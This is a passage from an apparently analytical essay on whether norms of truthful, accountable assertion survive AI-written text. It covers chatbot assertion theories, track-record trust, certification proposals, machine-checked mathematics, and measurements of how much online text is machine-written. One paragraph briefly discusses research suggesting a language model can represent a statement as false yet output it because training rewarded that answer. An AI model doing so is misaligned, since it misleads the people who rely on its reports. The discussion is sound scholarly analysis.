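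This is good evidence that people punish unreliable speakers under favorable conditions. The participants knew who had made the claim, and the experimenters told them whether it was true. A speaker's reputation may also matter less to a hearer who needs the speaker for other reasons, such as a manager who has nobody else to send to the client.

### Why groups would restore the rule

According to the coordination argument, an office that comes to accept "the software wrote it" as an excuse will regret it, because people who cannot take one another's word have to spend more to do anything together. An extreme version is the idea, for which Sperber and colleagues cite the philosopher David Lewis, that a shared language presupposes generally truthful speech. If people said "signed" as often of unsigned contracts as of signed ones, the word could hardly keep its meaning. No office will go that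 far, but a much smaller loss of trust can still cost it money.

In the earlier example, acting on a false report cost the firm $50,000, and checking a report cost the manager $1,000. Suppose the colleague can check for $100, since she already has the file open. While the office holds her to her word, she checks, and one report in a hundred is false. Each report then costs the firm $100 for her check plus an expected loss of $500, or $600 in total. If the office stops holding her to her word and false reports rise to five in a hundred, the manager has to check every report, at $1,000 each. If the firm handles a thousand reports a year, dropping the rule costs it an extra $400,000, which gives it a strong reason to bring the rule back.

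The argument has two weak points. First, a group may have a reason to restore a rule without any member acting on it, because the first person to demand an apology bears the awkwardness alone while everyone shares the benefit. A firm can solve this problem because its owners bear the whole loss and can give orders, but the members of an online forum mostly cannot. Second, the figures depend on the price of checking. If a new tool let the manager check a report reliably for $300, the firm would do better to check every report and stop caring whether the colleague had checked it.

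Doubt may make people more willing to commit themselves. In an experiment listed in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Judgment by NOMIS researchers* (2023), 48 people played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. They could pay to signal that they intended to cooperate, and those who felt less able to predict their partner were more willing to pay. The study is small and concerns promises to cooperate rather than factual claims, so it supports the argument only modestly.

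### Too much text and nobody to blame

The main objection is that enforcing the norms requires an identifiable speaker and time to check what she said, and both become scarce when machines can produce text so easily. A shopper might find two hundred reviews of a heater, all from accounts opened that month. He cannot tell who wrote them or check them all, and if he exposes ten as false, the culprit can open ten more accounts. Sperber and colleagues concede much of this. They think vigilance evolved for face-to-face conversation and does not prevent mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through whole populations.

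They answer that institutions can do what individuals cannot. Professions certify doctors and accountants and punish people who falsely claim the title. Courts question witnesses, and journals send papers to reviewers. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* applies the idea to newspapers and defines such institutions as systems whose function is to give audiences testimony good enough to believe and act on. A newspaper that checks a story spares each reader from checking it, and readers can blame the newspaper by name if the story is wrong.

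Keith Raymond Harris, whose work Cavedon-Taylor surveys, argues similarly that even if video footage becomes worthless as evidence on its own, viewers can still trust footage from a source with a good record. The source will have to work harder, though, to avoid passing on fakes. Likewise, the shopper does not need to know who wrote each review if he can hold the shop responsible for publishing it. If no one will take responsibility, he can ignore the reviews.

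Ignoring reviews also reduces the incentive to write fake ones, though honest reviewers lose their audience too. Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga, in Cavedon-Taylor's summary, compare deepfakes to harmless milk snakes, which share the bright colors of venomous coral snakes. If there were too many milk snakes, predators would stop avoiding bright colors and the disguise would be useless. They think photographs stay reliable because fakes are hard to make, because people punish some kinds of fakery, and because most people want photographs to be informative. The first reason largely no longer applies to text, so its reliability has to depend on the other two.

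Ordinary users can sometimes enforce a rule without knowing who they are dealing with. Habgood-Coote cites the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. Users could discredit an account without finding out who ran it, but its owner could start again under another name.

These replies work well where an employer, publisher or professional body stands between the writer and the reader and has something to lose. They work less well for text that reaches readers directly from strangers, and editors and reviewers also have limited time. If this view is partly wrong, the most likely reason is that people will keep holding colleagues and newspapers to the old norm but apply it to a shrinking share of what they read.

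Evidence against the view would be that people stop penalizing known senders for false statements. More fakes or less default trust would not refute it. Researchers could repeat the experiment by Vullioud and colleagues every few years with an added condition, in which the confident adviser turns out to be wrong and explains that an AI system drafted her advice. If she came to lose no more trust than the hesitant adviser, and participants expected other people to excuse her too, then answerability would have weakened even where it is easiest to enforce. The coordination argument also needs a deadline, because someone can always say that a group has not restored its rule yet. That argument would have failed if firms kept accepting the excuse for several years while losing money on false reports, and had no cheaper way to check them.

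## The views that new rules will replace the old ones

Some people expect the norms of assertion to weaken, and others expect them to hold. Two other views predict that new expectations will replace them. On the separate-rules view, readers will treat machine text as a separate category and keep their existing expectations of one another. On the track-record view, readers will care less about who takes responsibility for a claim and more about how often claims from the same source have proved true, and they will come to judge human speakers in the same way.

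### Whether machines can assert

A separate category makes most sense if a language model that produces the sentence "the contract is signed" is not asserting it. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that current models do not make assertions, because an asserter must meet two conditions and these models meet at most one.

One condition is that the outputs have a descriptive function, meaning that they are supposed to represent how things are. A model trained only to predict the next word fails this condition, since its outputs only have to be likely. Further training for correct answers may give them a descriptive function. The other condition is that people who deal with the system can sanction it. As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn mean that people must keep track of the system's credibility, the system must be sensitive to this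 tracking, and losing credibility must be bad for it. Users do learn which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings makes some models sensitive to those judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think current models have interests that a loss of credibility could harm.

They illustrate the point with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, yet it seems wrong to say that anyone has punished it or that its readings are assertions. If a chatbot is like this thermometer, people should treat its answers as instrument readings. A manager whose chatbot gives him the wrong delivery date can stop using it or complain to the company that sold it, but he has no reason to resent the chatbot or expect an apology from it.

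In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) reaches the same conclusion from a moral premise. In a good conversation, the speaker respects the hearer by trying to get things right for him. The hearer owes respect in return, because taking the benefit and giving nothing back is freeloading. Almotahari argues that nobody owes a language model this kind of respect, so models cannot be showing it to their users and therefore cannot pass on knowledge the way people do when they give their word.

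Almotahari requires only that an asserter be able to speak cooperatively. A con man could do so if he chose, so this requirement is consistent with the fact that he seems to make assertions despite having no respect for his victims. The premise that people owe models nothing is easier to dispute, since anyone who thinks a model might have moral standing will reject it.

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions overlooks abilities that chatbots have and thermometers lack. A chatbot can switch from stating facts to telling a story, give reasons for a claim when a user challenges it, and withdraw the claim when the user shows that it is wrong. They compare it to a toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" The toddler may only partly understand the word, knows little about what her listener is thinking, and has no reputation to protect. She is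 not yet fully asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is learning to assert. Williams and Bayne call this early stage proto-assertion and think that some chatbots have reached it by a different route.

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a machine cannot be insincere, because a machine whose output departs from its internal state has broken down. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, apply this to chatbots and conclude that people can rely on them but cannot trust them. Williams and Bayne cite experiments that bear on Bernard Williams's argument. Marks and Tegmark found patterns inside two language models that track whether a statement is true, and by altering those patterns they could make the models treat false statements as true. If a model can represent a statement as false and still produce it because its training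 rewarded such answers, it has not broken down in any ordinary sense. Its statement would fall short of a lie, but it would be closer to one than a malfunction is.

Critics of the idea of proto-assertion object that speech acts do not come in degrees. Nobody half-promises, and Mitchell Green and Jan Michel say that nobody half-asserts either. Williams and Bayne answer that children seem to acquire the ability to assert bit by bit. On their account, a reader should treat a chatbot somewhat as an adult treats a small child's report, asking what its answers are based on and giving them more weight as they prove reliable, without holding it fully responsible. If machine and human speech differ in degree, the boundary of the separate category is less clear, and people may have to redraw it each time the machines improve.

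### Learning from text that nobody asserts

Readers plainly learn things from chatbots, so a separate category also needs an account of how. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, proposes that a system gives "AI-testimony" when its output meets three conditions:

- It states a claim, or the reader can infer one from it.
- An AI system generated it, and an algorithm delivered it with no other person directly involved.
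- Receiving it feels similar to receiving the same claim from a person.

Freiman counts a virtual assistant's answer to a question about how many COVID-19 vaccine doses the world had administered by June 2021. The assistant looked up the number and replied with a figure of about 2.4 billion, in a sentence that nobody had thought of or decided to send. A prerecorded announcement at a railway station does not qualify, because a person composed it. Neither does a phone reading out a text message from the owner's brother, because the message is the brother's own testimony.

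Freiman thinks readers may gain knowledge from AI-testimony but should direct their trust and blame at the people and institutions behind the system. Freiman leaves open how to divide responsibility when many people contributed to an answer.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts the common philosophical view that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless because nobody intends anything by them. Users nevertheless get information from them by playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. People play such games to learn about the real world as well as for fun. Someone who says that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot asks the listener to imagine a boot to locate a real town. Similarly, a user who reports that "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" can pass on a true starting time, although on Mallory's view Siri has said nothing.

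People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they learn nothing about the world from it. They can learn from a pocket calculator because its outputs reliably match correct arithmetic. So on Mallory's view, a reader should go along with the conversation while asking how the system produces its answers and how well they match the facts. Williams and Bayne object that this treats chatbots like calculators and ignores differences in what they can do. But for a reader deciding whether to believe an answer, that objection matters less than whether the system's answers reliably match the facts.

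Mallory's account fits someone who knows she is using a chatbot, but not someone who argues with an automated social media account thinking it belongs to a person. Mallory grants that he is simply mistaken. The make-believe also ends when a person adopts the text as her own. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses a similar theory by Ruyant, who accepts that generated text becomes an email, a news story or a dissertation once somebody adopts it. Freiman's second condition sets the same limit. If the colleague has a model draft her report that the contract is signed and then sends it, the report is her testimony and the ordinary rules apply.

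The separate category therefore covers less than it first seems to. It covers a chatbot's answers to its own users but not the machine text that people send one another under their own names, whose readers may not know that a machine wrote it. Freiman's third condition makes the category harder to apply, because the more a system's output feels like a person's, the more easily readers will group it with human speech.

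Showing that machines lack some ability also would not settle whether people will adopt the category. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a place in a practice such as assertion is a status that people grant. If so, people could grant machines that status even if Butlin and Viebahn are right about machines' interests, much as the law lets a company sign a contract.

### Passing off machine text as one's own

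Supporters of separate rules also need a rule against presenting machine text as one's own, and the case for it does not depend on whether machines can assert. Suppose two people post the same paragraph about pruning apple trees. One has kept an orchard for twenty years, and the other pasted in a chatbot's answer. A reader can ask the orchard keeper what happened after a late frost, see whether she changes her mind in later posts, and trust her less next time if she was wrong. The other poster cannot explain the reasoning because he did none of it, but by posting the text as his own, he invited the reader to treat him as someone who could. On this argument, he failed the reader even if every sentence was true. He would have failed the reader even if the model had a mind, because its words would still not be his testimony.

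He could have avoided the problem by saying what he did. "I asked a chatbot about pruning and checked its answer against two gardening manuals" is an ordinary human assertion, and a reader can hold him to it.

Critics of this argument reply that they read most texts to learn about the world and care little about the writer's mental state. Some of them consider recent models more reliable than most people. Others point out that a person and a model may revise a text together so many times that it is unclear whose words they are. They add that ghostwriting raised the same issue long before chatbots.

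Both sides are right about some texts. If a post gives two factors of a 200-digit number, anyone can check them by multiplying, so it makes no difference whether a model found them. But a book of survivors' memories of a flood loses nearly all its value when readers learn that a model invented them. How much the source matters therefore depends largely on whether readers can check a claim without relying on the person who made it.

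### Judging claims by their record

The track-record view takes the critics' position further. It is based on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so its supporters need not ask whether a chatbot is sincere. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a boy with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and received an accurate diagnosis. They deny that such an answer is testimony because they think testimony depends on human social norms, but a parent in her position would care more about whether the answer was right than whether it counted as testimony.

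If readers became used to judging machines by how often their statements prove true, they might start to judge people the same way. A manager would stop asking whether a colleague meant what she said and would instead check how many of her reports had proved true. The norm would change, because nobody would reproach her for asserting something on a hunch as long as her record was good.

The test suits machines better than people because it requires many reports. Suppose the colleague has reported ten signed contracts and been right each time. Someone with a one-in-four chance of error on each report would still get all ten right about 6 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that her error rate is below 1 percent, the manager would need 299 correct reports in a row. A program that reads contract files might produce that many in a week, but a salesperson might not in ten years. The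 manager would also have to check all 299, and start again whenever the developer replaced the model.

A record is also better evidence of competence than of honesty. The colleague may have told the truth ten times because she had no reason to lie, but her bonus may depend on the eleventh contract. Expectations of sincerity and answerability are useful in such cases.

Some evidence suggests that people do not currently judge one another by results alone. In experiments by Pozzi and Mazzarella, participants trusted a speaker less when they learned that she had been right despite having only weak evidence. But the participants were judging individual people, and might be more forgiving of a service they had used a thousand times.

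Even reliabilists can see a drawback in the change. A model can reliably pass on truths that other people worked out, but its users may not learn why they are true. If people accept its answers without explanation, they may lose the habit of asking for reasons and the ability to judge them. A doctor who accepts a program's diagnoses because they are usually right may be unable to tell when one is wrong. Her patients also expect her to be able to explain and defend a diagnosis, and the program's overall accuracy does not relieve her of that duty.

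### Asking machines for certificates

In *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, Jülich (2026) proposes that when a machine's answer could affect someone's health, liberty or legal status, or a public debate, the machine should say yes or no only if it can produce a certificate, a statement of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can dispute. Otherwise it would have to answer "Undetermined." Jülich argues that reliability is not enough in these cases because a good record supports the system's answers in general but does not identify the grounds for a particular answer, so the person affected has nothing specific to challenge.

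Suppose a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption. The certificate might cite a committee's finding that payments bought favorable lease terms, together with a standard that counts corruption as serious above $500,000. The citizen can accept the finding and still ask why the threshold is set there. If the records do not show whether the payments exceeded $500,000, the chatbot has to leave the question open, even if its underlying model assigns a high probability to one answer.

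The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who thought that mathematicians may assert only what they have constructed a proof of. Nobody has proved whether the digit 7 appears infinitely often in the decimal expansion of pi, so Brouwer would not allow anyone to assert even that it either does or does not.

Jülich also proves what follows from dropping the verdict "Undetermined." If a machine could always return a certified yes or a certified no, running it would be a method for settling every question in its field. No such method exists for many questions. A machine that always gives a verdict must sometimes give one without grounds, treat a failure to prove one answer as proof of the other, or exclude the hard cases without disclosing it.

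This proposal combines parts of both views. Like the separate-rules view, it sets a requirement for machines that people do not set for each other. A journalist may report on the secretary without publishing a certificate because she can answer for the story afterward, whereas a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it. Like the track-record view, the proposal has readers rely on something they can inspect instead of on a speaker's sincerity. But Jülich does not think that a certificate can replace responsibility, since the institution that chose the $500,000 threshold still has to defend it.

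Most readers will probably not inspect certificates themselves. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, in which cues such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. The proposal would work only if auditors, journalists or opponents of the verdict checked the certificates and other people heard what they found.

### Machine-checked mathematics

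Mathematics comes closest to meeting Jülich's standard. No mathematician can verify every result she uses, a problem the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck." Mathematicians used to deal with it mainly by trusting authors, referees and one another. Many now also use Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013. Someone writes the proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says mathematicians value it mainly because it lets them work with people they have never met.

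It also lets them accept proofs from machines. The startup Axiom has a system that takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, which a separate checker then verifies. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that human mathematicians then add an explanation for other researchers. A reader who wants to know whether the formal theorem is true can rely on the check, without knowing how the system found the proof, whether it was in any sense sincere, or what its track record is.

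The reader does need to know what the theorem says, and the kernel cannot help her with that. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person has to judge whether that statement is the conjecture in the paper's title. For example, subtraction between natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who writes a conjecture with this subtraction but means the ordinary kind may get a valid proof of a different claim. Lean also lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the word "sorry," and everything built on that gap will then appear to go through. A reader can find such gaps with a search, but she has to understand the mathematics to find a mistranslated conjecture.

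On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The company warned in its notes that results without a formal proof might contain errors, according to Chen's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026). Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The proof checker Lean can catch many kinds of error, such as a proof that depends on a plus sign where there should be a minus. But if the wrong sign were in the formal statement, Lean could accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

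Withdrawing the manuscripts was also a way of answering for them. Someone had to concede that they were wrong and take them back so that other mathematicians would not build on them, and OpenAI had the standing to do this while the model did not. The figure of three out of 722, or 0.4 percent, counts only the mistakes that came to light within a day, so it is not the error rate of the collection.

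Other important facts about the release rest on OpenAI's word. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore made progress on about 9 percent of them. Judging the model by its track record requires knowing how many problems it was given, because 372 successes out of 400 would mean something quite different from 372 out of 400,000. But no proof checker can confirm that number, and outsiders cannot repeat the trial on a model they cannot use, so the track record is itself testimony.

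Mathematicians also expect more of one another than correct theorems. In August 2026, some of them accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results. In *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (Scientific American, 2026), a spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Fournier-Facio, a critic, replied that a company doing high-level research should be held "to the same academic standards that we are." Neither side suggested that machine-written mathematics can do without someone responsible for it. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI on the October release were modest about what it had achieved, calling it "the beginning, not the completion."

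Mathematics supports the track-record view on one point. Experts who once had to rely on an author's competence and honesty no longer need to when they only want to know whether a formal statement is true. They still rely on people to explain what the statement means and how the result came about, and to make corrections.

### Claims nobody can check

Few claims outside mathematics come with a proof, but readers can often check them later or with some effort. The manager can ask for a copy of the contract, and anyone can compare yesterday's forecast with today's weather. These checks can build up a track record, and readers may gradually come to rely on it in some cases where they now rely on sincerity and answerability.

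Advice is harder to check, because the person who follows it seldom learns how the alternative would have turned out. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes a way to test how widely a model's recommendation is supported. Suppose a model advises a bakery to lease its delivery vans instead of buying them. A tester could add details about the bakery's mileage and finances and see whether the advice stays the same. The paper distinguishes recommendations that have no support in the situation described, those supported only once certain details are filled in, those supported throughout the situation, and those supported beyond it. Such a test can expose advice that depends on an accident of wording, but a model may recommend the same mistake every time, so passing the test does not show that the advice is good. The paper itself keeps warrant separate from correctness.

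A witness's memory is the hardest case. Suppose a woman testifies that the traffic light was red when a van drove through it, and no camera recorded the junction. Nobody can repeat the event. She has probably never witnessed a serious accident before, so she has no record as a witness, and a general record of honesty would show little about how well she saw the light. Nobody could compile a better record, even in principle, if nobody ever finds out whether claims like hers are true. The court relies instead on her oath, the lawyers' questions and the penalty for perjury. Peirce had these arrangements in mind when he took the affidavit as his model of assertion.

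A language model cannot give this evidence in her place, because it was not there. Using one to help write her statement may make the statement less useful. If her statement includes the phrase "accelerated toward the junction" about the van, the lawyers need to know whether she remembers that or the model added it.

Much of what people tell each other cannot be checked. A patient reports a pain, an employee describes what her supervisor told her in private, and a friend explains why he did not call. The hearer has little to go on except the speaker's sincerity and what she stands to lose by lying. A track record is therefore unlikely to replace sincerity for all claims. If it does so for claims that people can check, a person's word may come to matter more for the rest.

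### What the four views predict

Supporters of the four views have rarely said what they expect to observe, but their arguments suggest some different predictions. The clearest test is how people react when they learn that a model wrote an accurate message that someone sent as her own. If people are adopting separate rules, they should mind, and the disclosure penalty (the drop in their opinion of the sender) should persist or grow, but if they are coming to judge by track record, they should stop minding.

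Carry-over is harder to interpret because two of the views predict it. The view that the norms are weakening predicts that people who use chatbots a lot will demand less of their colleagues. The view that track record is replacing sincerity predicts that they will demand different things, such as a log of past reports or a link to the evidence.

| | Norms weaken | Norms hold | Machines get their own rules | Track record replaces sincerity |
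|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default trust | Falls even between people who know each other | Stays high for known senders and falls for unidentified ones | Stays high for people, while machine text has to earn trust | Gives way to trust based on past accuracy, for people and machines alike |
| Penalties for undisclosed AI use | Fade as the practice becomes normal | Fall mainly on senders whose claims prove false or unchecked | Persist or grow, even when the text is accurate | Disappear when the text is accurate |
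| Carry-over | Strong: people expect less of one another | Weak | Weak, as long as people can tell the two kinds of text apart | Strong: people ask one another for records and evidence |
| Liability | Harder to enforce, as "the software wrote it" becomes an accepted excuse | Stays with the sender or publisher | New duties for those who build and run the systems | Depends on error rates and on whether someone checked |
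| Value of signed speech | Falls, because a signature commits the signer to less | Stays about the same | Rises, because a signature marks a text as human | Falls for claims that readers can check and rises for the rest |

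## How cheap text changes what a reader can infer

The four views differ on how people will respond to machine text, but all of them assume there is a lot of it. The quantity alone could change the norms if readers who meet machine text everywhere come to expect less of whatever they read. Whether that happens depends on how much machine text there is, and on what readers used to be able to infer from a text about the person who sent it.

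### How much text is machine-written

Researchers estimate the share of machine text in two ways. One is to use detectors, programs that look for the style of language models in individual texts. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl had archived between 2019 and August 2026. Detectors flag some human text and miss some machine text. Hardly any pages contained machine text before 2022, so Visokay and colleagues treated flags on older pages as false alarms. They used texts of known origin to estimate how much machine text the detectors miss. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited.

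*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), found a share of only 10 percent a month earlier, although it used the same archive and one of the same detectors. Pew looked only at English pages, where Visokay and colleagues put the share even higher, at 33 percent. Pew did not correct for machine text that the detector missed, but doing so would raise its figure only to about 14 percent if the detector catches about 73 percent of such text, as Visokay and colleagues' tests suggest. The rest of the gap probably comes from other choices, such as leaving out very short pages or setting a different threshold for flagging text. Visokay and colleagues report a margin of error of less than a percentage point either way, which clearly understates how uncertain their figure is.

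The share is higher among new pages, since much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after that release. The Pew Research Center cautions that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date and that these are not a random sample. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found about 35 percent among websites published by mid-2025. Graphite, a marketing agency, reports in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that AI wrote most of the text in half of new English articles, a share that has barely moved since early 2025. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged 9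 percent.

The other way is to count words across a large collection, without judging any single document. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, used the statistics of human and machine writing to estimate the share of each in press releases and consumer complaints. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the method's estimates were about two percentage points too high when tested on old complaints mixed with known amounts of machine text.

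*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates AI use by counting words that language models overuse, such as "these." Based on the trend up to 2022, 33 percent of biomedical abstracts in December 2025 should have contained "these," but 50 percent did. AI can only have added the word to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so it must have helped with at least 17 out of every 67, or 25 percent. The same calculation with a larger set of words gives 68 percent. Earlier studies that reported only the raw excess, here 17 percentage points, underestimated AI use.

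This method assumes that, without language models, people's vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) tried three assumptions about that trend and estimated that between 54 and 80 percent of astronomy papers in 2025 were written with such assistance. They also found that the telltale words are becoming less common as authors learn to avoid them, which will make later measurements harder. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) adapted Holzwarth and colleagues' method to Korean and found a steep rise in language associated with these models within a year.

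| Kind of text | Share | Period | Method | Known error or limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, all languages | 24% of pages | August 2026 | Two detectors, corrected | Weak on non-English text; leaves out short posts | Visokay and colleagues |
| Web pages in English | 10% of pages | July 2026 | One detector | About 1% false alarms; no correction for misses | Bestvater and colleagues |
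| New articles in English | 50% of articles | Early 2026 | Average of three detectors | Error rates mostly below 2%; no test on AI drafts that people edited | Graphite |
| US newspaper articles | 9% of articles | Summer 2025 | One detector | False alarms of 0.1% or less; cannot show how reporters used AI | Russell and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases | 16–24% of text | September 2024 | Word statistics | Showed 2–3% even before ChatGPT | Liang and colleagues |
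| UN press releases | 14% of text | July–September 2024 | Word statistics | May miss newer, subtler models | Liang and colleagues |
| Consumer complaints | 18% of text | August 2024 | Word statistics | About 2 points too high in tests | Liang and colleagues |
| Biomedical abstracts | 68% of abstracts | December 2025 | Excess of telltale words | Standard error of 2 points, if the old trend held | Holzwarth and colleagues |
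| Astronomy papers | 54% of papers | 2025 | Counts of telltale words | ±8 points, and perhaps 26 points too low | Saad and Ting |
| Korean journal abstracts | 42%, then 72% | 2025, then 2026 | Excess of telltale words | 49% and 81% with another threshold | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift* |

Someone still takes responsibility for much of this text, as an astronomer does when she signs a paper that a model has polished. The share of such text also tends to be lower where readers can easily find someone to hold responsible. Visokay and colleagues estimate 6 percent for pages on .gov and .edu sites, against 30 percent on .com sites, and Russell and colleagues flagged under 2 percent of articles in newspapers with a circulation above 100,000. But readers are mostly not told when a model was used. Only 0.81 percent of astronomy papers from 2025 disclose the use of a language model, and only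 7 of the 200 flagged newspaper articles that Russell and colleagues examined did so.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have studied when a reader can learn something about a sender from a message. In 1973 Michael Spence asked how a degree could help an employer choose between applicants even if it taught them nothing useful. Suppose a degree raises a graduate's lifetime pay by $100,000, and the effort of earning it costs an able student the equivalent of $60,000 and a less able one $140,000. Only able students will find it worthwhile, so an employer can infer ability from the degree. If a new tool cuts the effort to the equivalent of $20,000 for everyone, everyone will get a degree and employers will learn nothing from it. Making the degree harder to earn would not help if it were equally hard for both groups, because they would still make the same choice.

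In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) apply this theory to writing. They argue that a handwritten apology is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more effort and is harder to fake. Language models remove most of the effort, and readers can rarely verify who did the writing.

The effort of writing a plain assertion never made it credible, since "The contract is signed" takes two seconds to type whether or not it is true. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if it is free to send whether true or false. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the reader want similar things.

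A saleswoman tells her manager how far a deal has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 100 on which every value is equally likely. She wants him to think it is 10 points further along than it is. He can't believe an exact number, because she would add 10. But he can believe a vaguer report, in which she says "early" below 30 and "well advanced" above it. He then guesses the middle of the range she reports, which is 15 for "early" and 65 for "well advanced". If the true figure is 30, she wants him to believe 40, which is equally far from both guesses. Below 30, saying "early" brings his guess closer to the number she wants him to believe, and above 30, saying "well advanced" does, so she has no reason to lie. If she wanted him to overestimate by 25 points or more, he could learn nothing from what she said.

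AI changes nothing in this example, because talking already took almost no effort. Easier writing threatens messages that counted as evidence because they took effort, but it does not affect what people with shared interests can tell each other. Many assertions fall in between. They take little effort to make but carry a penalty for the speaker if someone discovers that they are false, as Peirce and Rini both emphasized. Machine text matters for these assertions mainly if it changes that penalty.

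Three examples with invented numbers show how this works for the effort behind a message, the penalty for lying, and the accuracy of what people read.

### An apology that anyone can write

Suppose 200 people each owe someone an apology, and half of them care about what they did. Of the 100 who care, 90 write a careful apology. Of the 100 who do not, 30 write one anyway, perhaps to avoid trouble. A reader who receives a careful apology can infer that the sender is one of these 120 people, 90 of whom care. The reader's estimate of the chance that the sender cares rises from 50 to 75 percent.

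Now AI makes careful apologies effortless, and 90 of the 100 people who do not care send one, as do 90 of the 100 who care. Receiving an apology therefore leaves the reader's estimate of the chance that the sender cares at 50 percent. Silence used to lower that estimate to 12.5 percent, because only 10 of the 80 silent people cared. Now 10 of the 20 silent people care, so silence also leaves it at 50 percent.

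Zhu and Molnar give a formula for how a reader should judge a sender who may have used AI:

I_U = p_H I_H + p_AI I_AI

I_U is the reader's impression of a sender who may or may not have used AI. I_H and I_AI are the impressions he would form if he knew that the sender or AI, respectively, had written the message, and p_H and p_AI are the probabilities of each. Suppose AI wrote only the 60 additional apologies, all for people who do not care. People wrote the other two thirds of the 180 themselves, and 75 percent of those senders care. The formula gives ⅔ × 75 + ⅓ × 0, which is 50 percent again. A reader who forgot about AI would still estimate 75 percent and think too well of the senders, roughly as Zhu and Molnar's participants did.

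The result depends on how much more often people who care send a careful apology than people who don't. They used to be three times as likely to send one, and now they are no more likely. If AI had raised the rate among people who don't care only to 60 percent, a careful apology would still raise the reader's estimate that the sender cares to 60 percent. The result also depends on how sure the reader was beforehand. If he was already 80 percent sure that a friend cared, a careful apology used to raise that to 92 percent, and now it leaves him at 80 percent.

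The example favors the view that norms will weaken, at least for messages readers valued as evidence of effort. It is a numerical version of Srivastava's judge, who learns less from a letter of remorse once a program could have written it. It also gives some support to separate rules, because if senders had to label AI apologies, an unlabeled one would bring the figure back to 75 percent. Labeling would work less well if people who care also use AI to find the right words. But the example shows only a loss of evidence. The reader may still think that wrongdoers owe an apology, and those who care can show it in ways that AI does not make easier, such as visiting in person.

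Similarly, an editor can now infer less about an author's English from the vocabulary of a biomedical paper. Language models overuse many uncommon words, such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable." Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, authors in countries where English is not the main language used such words much less than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. Few people will miss this signal, because vocabulary was always a poor guide to the quality of the research.

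The calculation does not use the total share of machine text, so the measurements above cannot supply its inputs. Researchers would need to know how often people send careful messages when they care and when they don't, with and without AI. Finding out who cares is difficult, but later conduct could serve as a test. A lender, for instance, could check whether borrowers who apologized carefully for a late payment were more likely to pay on time afterward, and whether that link has weakened since 2022.

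### An excuse that makes lying pay

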